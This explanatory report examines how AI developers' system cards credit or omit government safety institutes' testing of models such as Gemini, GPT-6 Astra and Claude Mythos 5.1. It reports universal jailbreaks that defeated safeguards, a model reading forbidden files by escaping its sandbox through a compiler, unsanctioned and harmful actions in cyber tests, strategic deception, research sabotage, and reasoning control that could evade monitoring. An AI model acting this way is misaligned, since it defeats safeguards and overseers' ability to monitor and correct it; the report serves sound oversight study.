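OpenAI then added that UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Blocking the reported attacks made them harder to use, but the institute evidently thought the underlying weakness remained. It also had reason to think attackers would need less skill in future, because in February it had published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

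OpenAI properly documented the fix for one of its own attacks by reporting success rates before and after it. An automated search, which took more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, produced a universal jailbreak that OpenAI tried on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. The attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks with the early safeguards running and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI did not publish both rates for UK AISI's jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell whether its mitigations against them worked.

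UK AISI's result is also missing from the six points at the front of the card that OpenAI calls the most important. In the point on safeguard testing, OpenAI says the testing was more intensive than for any earlier release and promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people report them. The card first reports that the institute broke the cyber safeguards every time it tried in the section on external testing.

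### Who retested the fixes

Across these documents, the companies report many fixes but very little about whether the institutes checked them:

| Source and weakness | Fix reported | Retest by the institute |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent card: seven universal attacks | All patched | Promised |
| GPT-5 card: one jailbreak past every layer | Under way at launch | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's post: more than a dozen UK AISI reports | Several kinds of fix | Repeated rounds; only an overall opinion given |
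| OpenAI's post: two flaws found by CAISI | Fixed within one business day | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's post: universal jailbreak | Safeguards restructured | Later versions shared; no result given |
| GPT-5.5 card: universal jailbreak | Several updates | Prevented by a configuration issue |
| GPT-5.6 card: universal jailbreaks in every round | Work on the specific attacks | Repeated rounds; new jailbreaks each time |

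None of these passages reports that an institute reran a particular attack and found that it no longer worked. The institutes must have done this at times, since testers in a second round would naturally start with what had worked in the first. But the companies have not published the results, so readers have to take each fix on trust. It is even harder to know whether the developer would have made the fix without the institute's testing.

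The public record contains even less about government safeguard testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In the card's section on jailbreak testing, OpenAI described its own automated attacks, SecureBio's test of the biological safeguards, and work by four private organisations, but no testing by governments. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model's abilities largely intact.

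The private testers' clean result on Astra may reflect a real improvement, because OpenAI had put much more effort into training the model to resist such attacks. But with GPT-5.6, OpenAI had dealt with everything the private testers found, and UK AISI still expected to find more. The clean result is therefore a poor guide to what the institute would have found on Astra, and OpenAI did not say in that section whether the institute had tried.

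OpenAI did rerun old attacks on the new model. It wrote that cyber jailbreaks "previously reported" to it had failed to produce working exploits that met its criteria on ExploitBench, another set of hacking tasks, but did not say who had reported them. If these included UK AISI's jailbreaks from April and July, this is the closest thing to a published retest of them.

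## Cards that leave government testers unnamed or unmentioned

OpenAI did not make clear whether UK AISI had attacked Astra's safeguards. In 2025, Google did not say whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at all. Its silence lasted five months and ended only after journalists and lawmakers had pressed for an answer, so the circumstances are unusually well documented.

### Five months of questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro

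Google released the model on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", without a card. When Fortune asked about safety testing, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had done its own evaluations before the release and that a model card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported a week later, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American institute had tested the model. They added that Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the British institute.

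Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because its release was experimental. Google meant to try the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a card at the full launch. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

A card followed on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and was six or eight pages long, depending on the news report. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release". According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that fine-tuned versions might therefore not get published results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the model they come from. The card did not mention outside testing, according to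 the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that did mention "third party external testers" but didn't identify them. In the text as of 9 May, Google wrote that both its own staff and these testers had examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". Google's staff had not run any open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks. Google noted that the outside testers covered chemistry, but the card omits their results. The only chemistry results in the card are therefore multiple-choice scores.

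The May version does name the British institute, in a footnote where Google explains that other people can run some of its hacking challenges with Inspect, the institute's testing framework. A reader who searched the card for the institute would find this footnote but not learn whether the institute had tested the model.

### The lawmakers' letter and Google's answer

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by 60 British parliamentarians. Its web page now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish a timetable for its safety reports. They also asked it to disclose, for every release, which government agencies and independent testers took part and exactly when, which is more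 than any rule in force requires.

Google replied the same day that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, went through safety checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the statement, which describes these checks as part of Google's "development process". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, though most people would take the statement to mean that the institute had tested the model before release.

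So UK AISI had access, but too late to affect the original release. Google did not say when access began or what the institute tested or found. The institute may have had the model before Google finished the general-availability version in June, and if so, Google could fairly call that testing before the full launch. But by June the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for nearly three months. Google's answers also did not mention the American institute, which left half of Fortune's original question unanswered.

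PauseAI argued that Google had explicitly violated its promise to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, because Google would not answer even when reporters asked. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The promise sets no deadline, so a strict reading may favour Google. But the public did not learn until August that the British government's testers had not seen the model before its release in March, and the promise is worth little if a company can keep it while disclosing so late.

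Like Google, OpenAI published a safety report late. Its report on Deep Research came out 22 days after the tool's release in February 2025. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Google's words for its outside testers

Google has described its outside testers in much the same way since its first Gemini report. *Gemini* (2023) says that Google had begun working with "a small set of independent external groups". The Gemini 1.5 report (2024) repeats the phrase and adds that Google paid the groups and that they included academic, civil society and commercial organisations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists only "civil society and commercial organizations".

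| Document | Google's term for the testers | Version they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 report, December 2023 | "small set of independent external groups" | A December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini Ultra |
| Gemini 1.5 report, 2024 | Same phrase | A February 2024 checkpoint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, from 28 April 2025 | "third party external testers" | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 report, mid-2025 | "small set of independent external groups" | Preview 05-06, not the final version |
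| Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | "specialist independent groups" | "a similar earlier version" |

Google's statement that August shows that it is unsafe to conclude from the Gemini 2.5 report that no government took part. Readers would naturally conclude this because a government institute is neither a civil society group nor a business. UK AISI may have received the model after Google finished the report, or Google may treat government testing as separate from the paid programme that the report describes. In the second case, the passage on outside testers would be accurate but would omit the tester that the lawmakers were asking about.

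Google had no general objection to naming the institutes. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper about its evaluation methods, Google DeepMind wrote that it had given the British and American institutes overviews of those methods and supported their work on evaluations. The passage does not credit the institutes with testing Gemini.

The Gemini 2.5 report is more open about other limits of the testing. The outside groups spent "a number of weeks" on a preview version labelled 6 May, six weeks after the public release, and did not test the final version. Google also said it had not arranged outside testing of its smaller Flash models.

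Google also reported some of the groups' results. The groups found Gemini 2.5 Pro markedly better at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and about as capable of scheming as other models they had examined. Its answers on chemistry and biology were often accurate but too general to help an attacker. The groups also tested for extremism and threats to democracy, where Google had no matching tests of its own. Google passed those findings to the relevant teams for monitoring and mitigation "where necessary", but did not report whether the teams changed anything.

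### Findings without names for Gemini 3 Pro

By November 2025 Google was publishing outside findings in nearly every area of risk. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes these:

- In chemistry and biology, the model could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made them do worse.
- On radiological and nuclear risks, the testers rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
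- It did some hacking tasks faster than people, but still struggled with hard ones.
- It was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not reliably complete complicated sabotage.
- In certain limited circumstances, it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception".

This is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about the institutes' work in 2024, when they named the testers but gave no results. Google's report refers to the testers throughout as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several tested each area. If UK AISI was among them, the report contains government findings that outsiders can't identify as such.

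Google wrote that the outside findings "informed the CCL determination", its decision on whether the model had reached a critical capability level. Anthropic used the same weak verb about the institutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google repeatedly described the outside results as consistent with its own and said they confirmed that its approach was effective, but it did not identify any decision they had changed.

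Google's experts reviewed the deception finding and concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. They may well be right, but because the testers are unnamed, readers cannot ask the testers whether they agree, or whether "certain limited circumstances" fairly summarizes what they saw. A writer on the newsletter thezvi argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model comes out, even if their full reports took longer. The writer hoped that the testers included government institutes but could find nothing to verify it.

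Google named one outside organisation in the report, Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a randomised trial of whether AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with practical laboratory work. Google used the trial's preliminary results as background. It did not name the people who tested Gemini 3 Pro itself.

Google soon named three of the testers left anonymous in its November report. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), posted on Google DeepMind's website on 11 December 2025, lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that test its models, "including Gemini 3". A spokesperson had given TIME the same three names for Gemini 2.5 Pro in August. Google could evidently name these companies in public, so confidentiality is a poor explanation for leaving them out of the November report, unless they agreed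 to be named for Gemini 3 only afterwards.

The post is less clear about whether UK AISI tested Gemini 3. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but they mentioned Gemini 3 only in the later sentence about the private companies. They also did not specify whether UK AISI usually gets models before or after release. Gemini 2.5 Pro would fit their description even though the institute received it late.

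The post announced a new research agreement, which the AI Security Institute also announced on its own site. It covers ways of monitoring a model's reasoning, the emotional effects of AI on its users, and simulations of AI's economic impact. Google promised to share models, data and ideas with the institute and to publish joint reports. The public could eventually learn a good deal about Google's models from this work, but Isaac and Larter described the agreement as being about research and did not promise that future cards would report the institute's tests.

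### Gemini 4

Google has since moved to much longer documents. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs past 90 pages. It has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing" and sections with the same title on weapons risks, hacking and manipulation. A separate section is called "Working with Other Third Parties". Google may be separating its paid testers from other partners, such as governments, but the section titles don't identify anyone.

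The general section on external testing and the section on other third parties are each about a page long. Readers looking for information about UK AISI or CAISI should check both, since the Gemini 2.5 case shows that a description of Google's testing programme may not cover everyone who tested the model.

Argon also raised the question of what counts as deployment again. IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by 1 October Google had begun giving the model to selected cyber defenders and partners, while holding back wider access for more safety and performance testing. Google's account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), came out on 13 October. This restricted release is easier to defend than the "experimental" release of 2025, because the general public did not have the model during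 the testing.

Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model, which Google called its strongest. Statements about who tested Argon may not apply to Carbon.

Google seems to have changed its practice on access since the spring of 2025. By July 2026, it was one of three companies that Narayan, the British AI minister, listed as giving UK AISI early access to their main models. His statement is more direct than anything in the Gemini documents up to the end of 2025.

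### xAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

The other two companies Narayan included were OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not include xAI, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. If a card from one of these four leaves out UK AISI, the most likely reason is that the institute did not test the model before release.

In America, by contrast, xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind signed access agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so their later models may have had government testing that a card could acknowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, a month before the agreement. In its introduction, xAI presents the tests, which cover malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation, as its own work. A card for a model released after May would better show whether xAI mentions CAISI.

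xAI has also released a major model without publishing any safety report at the time. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and TIME found that there was still no report at the end of August, although outsiders had tested the model. OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1 that year, announcing that it would not publish a report at all because the model was "not a frontier model". When a developer publishes no card, the lack of an acknowledgement is no evidence about testing either way.

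Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised it too. Meta's documents for a newer model, Muse Spark, seem better. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* groups them with Anthropic's Claude 4 card as examples of a recent style where external evaluations are much more explicit than they were for GPT-4. But private companies do most external evaluations, so this is not a sign that a government tested Muse Spark.

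Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to models that other developers built, and any acknowledgement of government testing of those models would normally be in the original developer's card. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon, for example, would need to look in Anthropic's documents. Both companies also build their own models. Microsoft's have been open to CAISI under the agreement since May 2026. Amazon was neither on Narayan's list nor among the companies that signed with CAISI that month, so there is less reason to expect its cards to mention a government tester.

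### Chinese models with public weights

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the institutes can test these models without permission. UK AISI has tested GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. It found that their hacking abilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

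The institutes run tests like these after the release, without the developer's involvement. Z.ai and DeepSeek therefore had nothing to acknowledge when they wrote their documents, and not mentioning a British or American institute was not a failure of disclosure. The developers could add the results to a later version, but they have no obvious duty to. Readers have to look for the results on the institutes' websites.

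A Chinese developer may still have a government tester at home to acknowledge, as Z.ai had for its earlier GLM-4.6.

### What silence can mean

There are at least four ordinary reasons a card might not mention a government tester. Perhaps no institute tested the model, one tested it in confidence, one found nothing the company thought worth reporting, or one delivered its results too late to include. The card would look the same in each case, but other evidence can often distinguish them.

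Whether a test took place is the easiest question to settle, because the answer is yes or no. A company can volunteer the answer, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google did for outside testing of its Flash models. Otherwise someone has to ask. Fortune got no answer in April 2025, but 60 parliamentarians and two news organisations got one in August. The answer must include a date, because "UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5" was true but misleading about the release. Readers also cannot assume that a company that gave an institute its last model gave it the next one. In September 2026, for example, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

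An institute could also say whether it tested a model, but it has reasons to be careful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to demand models and depends on the companies' goodwill. If the institute publicly corrected the impression a card gave, it might find the next model harder to get. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it did no testing. Ministers are in a better position to answer, and Narayan did so in general terms.

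Confidentiality can justify leaving out a finding or a method, but the fact that testing took place is much less likely to be sensitive. Google disclosed that fact about Gemini 2.5 Pro as soon as the letter became news. The best evidence that secrecy was the reason for an omission would be a sentence in the card saying so, and OpenAI came close to writing one for o1. A company that can't say this in its card could let the institute confirm that a restriction exists.

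Companies have good reason to publish a clean result from a government tester, and Google reported many reassuring findings from its private testers of Gemini 3 Pro. A card that doesn't mention a tester is therefore weak evidence that the tester found nothing. To show that an institute had found nothing notable, a company would have to publish what the institute tested, how long it had, and what would have counted as a problem. Without those details, "nothing notable" could also describe a few days of automated tests, or a finding that the company's staff decided not to worry about.

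Lateness is the easiest explanation to check, because it depends on dates. If a company published the dates on which an institute received the model and reported back, anyone could compare them with the date of the card. Later documents also help, because a company that had run out of time could add the results in its next revision. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI after the release, so lateness may explain why the institute was missing from the card of 16 April. It is a less convincing explanation for the institute's absence from the longer version of 28 April, the update of 9 May and the technical report that summer. If the institute had the model by then, Google could have said so even without results to report. Only the date on which Google gave the institute access would settle the matter, and Google has not published it.

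## Models released without UK testing beforehand

In September 2026 Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for biology and hacking, went only to vetted organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the newspaper's unnamed sources said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute.

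The Cabinet Office, which had taken over the institute that summer, told the Financial Times that it "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". This statement does not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the government disclosed whether the institute would get the model later.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The claim can only be true of Anthropic's leading models, because the company had arranged no government testing of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it did not count as a frontier model. Anthropic could hardly say the same of Mythos 5.1, which it called its "latest and most capable" model in the system card.

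UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1 after the launch, as any customer could, but it would learn little about the new model's hacking ability. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request about hacking, Fable 5.1 usually passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's own hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. A tester needs Mythos 5.1 with the cyber safeguards off to measure the new model's hacking ability.

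Anthropic's staff had that access, and in their tests Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. They judged that it was approaching the higher of the company's two tiers of cyber risk. The private firms in the card's cyber chapter tested only Fable 5.1's safeguards, so all the chapter's evidence on the model's hacking ability comes from Anthropic. UK AISI has measured hacking ability for other cards, and its results would have been a useful check.

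### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

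The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That differs from checking whether a model is safe to release. Such a review might mainly give American agencies time to fix weaknesses that the model could find in their networks.

Mythos 5 fits the official's account. Ticong notes that Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations after a US government review, but UK AISI was still allowed to test it. GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with that account. UK AISI tested it before OpenAI published the card on 3 September, and OpenAI did not mention CAISI in the card. American officials may have reviewed Astra even earlier, but readers cannot tell from the card.

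Politico described a rule about the order of testing, which would delay British testing without banning it. But a delay past a model's launch date has much the same effect on that release as a ban, because the findings come too late to inform the release decision or the original system card.

The request became public two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to those releases. According to the article's subheading, Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model, but the headline is only that the companies "could" withhold models. Neither company had answered the outlet's questions by publication.

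These reports rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations | Anthropic's launch announcement |
| UK AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model | Acknowledged by the institute's director, Henry de Zoete |
| The decision caused concern in Whitehall | The Financial Times' unnamed sources |
| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models | Politico's unnamed sources and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
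| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's report that Anthropic appeared to have agreed |
| UK AISI did not get Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before release | News reports, without confirmation from either company |

The request is fairly well supported, since officials from both governments spoke about it, though anonymously. According to Stan, both companies declined to comment. The White House did not answer reporters' questions.

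Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less certain. The news reports do not give the date of the White House's request, so it may have come after the launch. Another possible reason is that Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July cyber tests. Ticong reports that Anthropic responded in August by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring. If the pause covered UK AISI, the institute could have lost its testing time without any pressure from the White House.

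The American explanation still seems more likely. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". That suggests American officials had a say in which foreign organisations could use the model. Earlier in the year they had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

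### What the Mythos 5.1 card says about the institutes

In the safety chapters of the card, dated 1 September, Anthropic does not list UK AISI or CAISI among the testers or say that UK AISI had no access to the model. Both names do appear in the card, so someone who searched for them could easily think they were listed as testers.

A section on prompt injection mentions both institutes, which helped Gray Swan create a benchmark on which Anthropic reports results. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks chosen from submissions to public competitions. Gray Swan ran the test and found that an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The institutes could help create the benchmark without access to Fable 5.1.

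UK AISI appears again in a section on whether Mythos 5.1 can control its own chain of thought. A model that can deliberately leave things out of its reasoning may be harder to monitor. Anthropic told the model to follow simple instructions while it reasoned, such as avoiding a certain word. Anthropic used two prompts, one from the original research and one from UK AISI that had drawn out more of this ability in earlier Claude models. Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning better than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview.

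UK AISI's prompt may well have made that result more informative, but Anthropic ran the test, and the institute could have supplied the prompt months before Mythos 5.1 existed. A card can therefore credit an institute with a real contribution to a safety test even if the institute had no access to the model.

### The incident that the card leaves unnamed

Anthropic had a more obvious reason to mention UK AISI. In the alignment chapter, it admits that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the "publicly disclosed cyber-evaluation incidents". It links to its own post about the incidents but does not name the evaluators. UK AISI's July tests fit the description, although Anthropic may also have meant other incidents.

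Outside testers had exposed a blind spot in Anthropic's methods, and the company wrote that this had made it more interested in understanding what its evaluations would miss. If UK AISI was one of those testers, its work affected how Anthropic assesses its models. Readers of the card would need to know about the institute's August report to make the connection.

The same chapter introduces new measurements, including how often a model tries to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment it is supposed to work in) and whether it takes seriously harmful actions after deciding that its surroundings are not real. Anthropic says it added them because models are increasingly able to escape and cause real harm. Anthropic does not credit UK AISI's report, though the new measurements cover similar behaviour.

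Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on these measurements and about as well as Opus 5. Ticong reports that in another Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. It also released Mythos 5.1 before finishing a separate review of the transcripts from UK AISI's testing of Mythos 5.

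### Wording carried over from earlier cards

The card's passages on outside testing omit Anthropic's old sentence about its "continued effort to partner with external experts", which used to introduce the two institutes. Other familiar wording remains in the section on outside tests of the cyber safeguards, which begins "As with previous models, we worked with contracted external testers". This is accurate for the private firms but does not cover government institutes, which test under voluntary agreements. A reader would probably infer that nothing important about outside testing had changed.

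The summary of METR's work also closely follows one in an earlier card. In June, Anthropic wrote of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion", referring to its own conclusion about automated AI research. In September, it wrote that METR had "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

In its own statement, which Anthropic printed in full later in the September card, METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, which supports Anthropic's assessment. But METR also found that one result was consistent with "an above-trend increase in specific capabilities" relevant to AI research, whereas Anthropic's summary describes the model's effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. METR added that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied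 with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The METR passage also shows what a card can disclose about an outside tester. METR had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It disclosed that it had used another source it could not describe. A card could give the same details about a government tester without revealing dangerous methods.

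### Unnamed partners and the missing American test

A government may have tested the model even if no government tester is named, because Anthropic left some of its outside partners anonymous. One partner put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had not hidden its actions or changed anything outside the evaluation.

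The card also refers to two other observations by outside partners without describing them. Readers know about these from a review by an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic asked to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The published review describes the draft as accurate but notes that Anthropic had internally grouped the sandbox incident with two others. Anthropic explained that it needed a third party's approval to describe the other two. It did not consider either as concerning as the sandbox incident.

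These partners could be private firms or government bodies, including CAISI. At the front of the card, Anthropic thanks its outside testers and says it describes their specific contributions in the relevant sections, but the two withheld observations are exceptions.

Stated US policy implies that American officials tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, but Anthropic does not describe such a test in the card's safety chapters, where CAISI appears only as a partner in creating the benchmark. According to Jones, Anthropic says in the launch announcement that it is coordinating with the US government on wider access and that it worked with the government to develop its programme for vetting life scientists. The public therefore learned that the government was involved in deciding who could use the model, but not whether any government testing had found faults in it.

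A new rule in the card could affect later government tests. Anthropic wrote that it was tightening its security requirements and that external evaluations "must now be run with our blocking classifiers enabled". UK AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers for its July tests. The rule appears in the section on prompt injection, and Anthropic did not say whether governments are exempt. If they are not, UK AISI could have access to the next model but be unable to repeat the tests that exposed the problems with Mythos 5.

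### The models that followed

Anthropic's October summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 do not name a government tester either. The Haiku summary credits both institutes only with the benchmark. It uses CAISI's new name, CAISSI, so the presence of the new name in a summary does not mean that the agency tested the model.

Readers can conclude little from the lack of a government tester for these two models, because Anthropic says that Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier and that Sonnet 5.5 is not more capable than its most advanced models.

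Opus 5.5 is a more important case because Anthropic called it "our new leading model" and so could not reasonably leave out government testing on the grounds that the model was behind the frontier. Kelly's article suggests that UK AISI did not have Opus 5.5 before release, but does not give the date the institute received it.

UK AISI had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, when it published results on the model. The White House request therefore did not permanently prevent the institute from accessing OpenAI's newer models. However, the request concerned access before release, and the publication date does not show whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra that early.

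### Could a reader of the cards have noticed?

On its own, the Mythos 5.1 card gives little reason to suspect that anything had changed. It describes work by several outside testers, names both institutes, and says the company worked with contracted testers as before.

A reader who compared this card with older ones would have been more likely to notice the change. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic repeatedly named the institutes as testers of its leading models, but in this card it credited them only with a benchmark and a prompt. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (CAISS is a research centre, not the American CAISI) compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards to assess how transparent and verifiable they were.

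Comparing system cards could only have suggested that UK AISI had not tested the model before release, since a card can omit a government tester for several ordinary reasons. Anthropic could have settled the question in one sentence, as it did for Sonnet 4.6. It may have said nothing because the US government wanted its request kept private, although none of the news reports says so. The public learned that UK AISI had not tested the model beforehand from the Financial Times, and later from the institute's director.

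## What the institutes' own reports add to the cards

The public learned from sources other than the system card that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. For a few other models, the institutes have published their own accounts of their tests, which readers can compare with what the developers wrote. These accounts came out between about one week and three months after the models, so readers could not make the comparison at launch.

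### The joint reports of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed in a single sentence that US AISI and UK AISI had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's summary of the institutes' joint report, published four weeks later, gives results in biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published in December, includes both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its comparison models.

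| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
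| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of Claude's scores are not alarming. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences like this may fall within the margin of error.

The biology results are a little more worrying. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Claude did about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When US AISI gave "Sonnet 3.5" access to bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes passed those of the experts. The summary doesn't specify whether this was the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the new one. A card that reports only a model's unaided scores could therefore understate how useful it is in a laboratory. UK AISI also had biology findings but chose not to publish them.

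The safeguard results are the most important findings that Anthropic's addendum left out. US AISI found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and found that it could routinely defeat the version of the safeguards it tested. Readers who took the addendum's sentence about joint testing to mean that the safeguards had held up would have been wrong.

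Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 because it judged that the model was not capable enough to need stronger protection, and the report doesn't contradict that decision. Weak safeguards matter less on a model that can give an attacker little useful help. The institutes also pointed out that companies have other ways to prevent misuse, that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, and that their results could not establish how risky the model was. Anthropic could have included the finding with these qualifications.

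OpenAI, by contrast, said in the o1 card that it had left out the institutes' results. The institutes published them 13 days after the card. O1 performed about as well as the comparison models in most areas. The exception was cryptography, where it solved three hacking challenges that no other model had solved. Little in the results would have embarrassed OpenAI, so it probably had an ordinary reason for leaving them out.

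The o1 report also explains why it mattered that OpenAI had written only "a version of the o1 model". The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version. These faults may partly explain o1's low score in software engineering, 50% against 67% for the best comparison model.

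OpenAI's sentence also omitted two other facts. The American testers had help from specialists at other agencies, including the National Security Agency for hacking and the National Institutes of Health for biology. The December report, unlike the November one, covers no tests of safeguards. Readers who assumed that "pre-deployment evaluations" meant the same thing for both models would have thought that o1's safeguards were tested too.

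The institutes' November and December reports give different scores for the same four comparison models. The best score among them on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 36% to 46%, although the institute described the set of 47 challenges in the same words. On the American machine-learning test, Claude averaged 57% in November, but none of the four averaged more than 49% in December. The changes testers made to help o1 may have raised some scores, but they don't obviously explain why Claude's fell. Neither summary mentions the shift. Since scores from two government reports can differ by eight or ten points even when the models are the same, a mismatch between a card and a report doesn't by itself mean that the developer made a mistake.

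### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

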